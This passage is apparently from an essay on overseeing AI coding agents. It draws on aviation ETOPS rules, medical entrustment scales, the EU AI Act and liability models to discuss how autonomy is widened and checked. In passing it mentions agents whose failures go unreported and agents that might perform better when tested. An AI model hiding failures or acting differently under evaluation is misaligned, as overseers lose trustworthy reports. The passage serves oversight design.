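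The measure is rough. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has caught 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Her score will also overstate the share of real errors she catches if the planted ones are easier to spot. And somebody has to remove the four she missed before the code reaches customers.

People may also not know what they have permitted an agent to do, and a display can show them. *Assistant or Actor?* notes that users of current agents cannot inspect a planned sequence of actions before it runs, set a permission level for each action or review a structured log afterward. The paper recommends showing users the limits of what an agent may do and the side effects of its actions, and separating advice from action. For the programmer, a panel might show that the agent can edit the shop's code and create files but cannot send email. It could also list every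 permission added since the last renewal, so that the programmer can see any gradual widening.

The study supports the need for such displays but did not test them. A display helps only if she reads it and understands the effects it describes. The permission system should generate it, because an agent that misunderstands its limits would describe them incorrectly. For actions that need no approval, Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger that the user can read later. They also say these actions should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

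*Assistant or Actor?* suggests that software could infer an agent's permissions from a user's past approvals and interventions. This would spare her from writing rules, but it could make the problem worse. If she approved 50 commands without reading them because she was tired, the software would treat those approvals as her policy.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose many ways to help reviewers stay attentive and use their own judgment. A reviewer could write down what she expects a change to do before she reads the agent's account, so that the account doesn't shape her opinion. The agent could group related edits and offer options at important points. An employer could watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that reviewers have stopped looking closely. Regular work without AI would preserve the skills reviewers need.

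Most of the evidence for these supports comes from other kinds of automation. Training looks like a weak remedy for silent failures, because Skitka's students missed as many unannounced events after learning about the typical errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance. A reviewer who knows her employer times her can also leave a page open without reading it.

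Breaks, rotation, planted errors, audits and separation of roles keep working when a reviewer's judgment is failing. Separation of roles means that the person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it. A company can arrange this, but a programmer working alone cannot, because the person reviewing the fix is also the person who wants it finished.

### How twin-engine airplanes earned longer routes

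Aviation offers a long-running example of autonomy that grows in fixed steps. If an airplane with two engines loses one, it has to reach an airport on the other, so regulators limit how far its route may take it from one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls flights beyond the basic limit extended operations, or ETOPS. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the main steps:

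- In 1953, the limit was 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport on one engine.
- In 1985, the FAA allowed 120 minutes for airlines with 12 months' experience of the same combination of airplane and engine.
- In 1988, it allowed 180 minutes after a further 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) then turned the program into formal rules and expanded it. Approvals beyond 180 minutes are mostly limited to particular regions, so that airlines get only the freedom their routes need.

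The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, which sets out the design requirements, normally calls for 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide when a manufacturer relies on an airplane's record. Airlines flying these routes must also monitor their own engines.

| Maximum time from an airport | Worldwide rate required for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's own rate that triggers an investigation |
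|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or less | Above 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or less | Above 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 or less | Above 0.02 |

A rate of 0.02 means five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. The FAA approves the airplane's design separately from the airline's operation. If an airline's rate is too high because of poor maintenance, the FAA may reduce the airline's limit. But it does not revoke approval for a high rate alone, partly because one shutdown can distort a small fleet's rate.

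The FAA also makes airlines prepare for failure, however good the record is. Airlines have to carry enough fuel for a diversion and regularly test whether standby power units start in flight, sampling every airplane instead of the same few. They are supposed to avoid having one technician do the same job on both engines, because the technician could repeat a mistake. A company using agents could likewise test its backups and have a different person, or at least a different model, check the work.

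Manufacturers can now get approval through extensive testing instead of a service record, and by 2008 most later airline approvals had come without prior experience of the particular airplane and engine. Testing could also replace part of an agent's record, but engineers understand engine failures much better than anyone understands agent failures.

The comparison is weakest for silent failures. A crew knows when an engine has stopped, and the airline must report the shutdown within 96 hours, but an agent's unreported failure may stay hidden until an auditor looks for it. Unlike an agent, an engine can't perform better just because it is being tested or because longer routes depend on its record. The programmer also saves time whenever she widens her agent's permissions, whereas the FAA doesn't profit from longer routes.

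### How medical trainees earn independence

Doctors in training gain independence one activity at a time. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced the idea of entrustable professional activities in 2005. Each is a unit of clinical work, such as admitting a patient, that supervisors can hand to a trainee who has shown the necessary competence. A common scale has five levels:

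1. The trainee only observes.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with a supervisor available at short notice.
4. The trainee acts without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

Supervisors use observed work, case discussions and colleagues' opinions to judge how much supervision the trainee needs for the next case. An individual supervisor makes these decisions day to day, and a committee may decide on formal promotion.

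This system takes honesty into account without letting it widen autonomy on every task. Kennedy and colleagues found that truthfulness affects how far supervisors trust a trainee, but a trainee who reports every mistake on the ward doesn't earn the right to perform surgery alone. The programmer could treat her agent the same way. After a year of honest reports on bug fixes, she might move it to level 4 for that work and leave it at level 2 for the live database.

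AI agents lack some of what makes gradually widening autonomy work for medical trainees. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* notes that agents do not inherently bear professional responsibility, absorb an organization's norms or respond to career incentives and penalties as people do. A trainee, by contrast, risks her career if she conceals an error. She is also the same person a week after her promotion, whereas an agent may be running on a new model a week after it is given more autonomy. And if she misunderstands a procedure, she can harm only her own patients, while an agent's misunderstanding may affect every company that uses it.

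### Legal duties and liability

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends even when it is wrong.

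These duties are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 will probably not apply to an ordinary coding agent. Even where it applies, it does not set a maximum miss rate or specify how many runs reported as successful must be audited. A company might therefore train its staff about automation bias and install a stop button, yet check none of those runs. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks describe what overseers must do but rarely address whether they realistically can do it.

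Liability instead gives people a financial reason to check an agent's work. Suppose checking a silent run costs the programmer $5 and always reveals a failure, 3% of silent runs fail, and each failure costs her employer's customers $400. Each check prevents $12 of harm on average. She should check every run if she has to compensate the customers, but she gains nothing by checking if they bear the loss. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organization should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

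Liability is less effective when users trust the agent too much. If the programmer believes only 1% of silent runs fail, she expects a check to save her $4 and skips it, even though she is fully liable. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model this problem with a manufacturer who chooses how accurate to make an AI and a user who chooses how much effort to put into her own judgment. If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is best. The manufacturer still has reason to make the AI accurate, because the user will pay less for one that exposes her to claims.

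If she overestimates the AI, giving the manufacturer a share of the liability can be better because it limits how much the manufacturer can profit from her mistake. Under some conditions it also leads her to put more effort into her own judgment, but not always. In the example, if half the liability moved to the developer, the programmer's expected saving per check would fall to $2, leaving even less reason to check unless the agent also changed.

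The model is theoretical and covers systems that advise a person, not agents that act overnight. It also assumes that courts cannot observe the user's effort. Agents' logs might weaken that assumption, since they can record whether anyone opened a report and for how long. Obidzinski and Oytana note that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to include software, but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

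### Competition and impatience

An obvious objection to these limits is that people will remove them. Shavit and colleagues describe an adoption race in which a software company lets agents write code unsupervised because it believes its competitor does and fears losing customers, even though both companies would have preferred to go more slowly. They also expect price competition to discourage monitoring, because having a second copy of the same model check everything an agent writes could double the computing cost. Users apply pressure too. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and many Claude Code users had bypassed its permission prompts.

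The objection is strongest against measures that require a busy person to accept a delay every day, such as approving each command, predicting a result before seeing it or reading a display. It is weaker against limits she can't lift herself. If her employer withholds the database password, her impatience makes no difference. Recoverable deletion takes no effort from her, and a permission that ends automatically when the model changes takes none until she has to renew it. Audits by someone outside her team depend on her employer's patience rather than hers, and liability to customers gives the employer a reason to keep paying for them.

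An employer can set rules for its own staff but not for its competitors. The FAA extended the 60-minute limit under industry pressure and later made the experience requirements more flexible, but the limits applied to every airline it regulated, so none could gain an advantage by ignoring them. No comparable authority sets permissions for coding agents, so companies have to choose limits they can keep up while their rivals do less. Auditing 56 silent runs a month takes about 19 hours at 20 minutes each, and many companies could sustain that under competition. Far fewer would spend 1,000 hours on each class of task every time the model changed.
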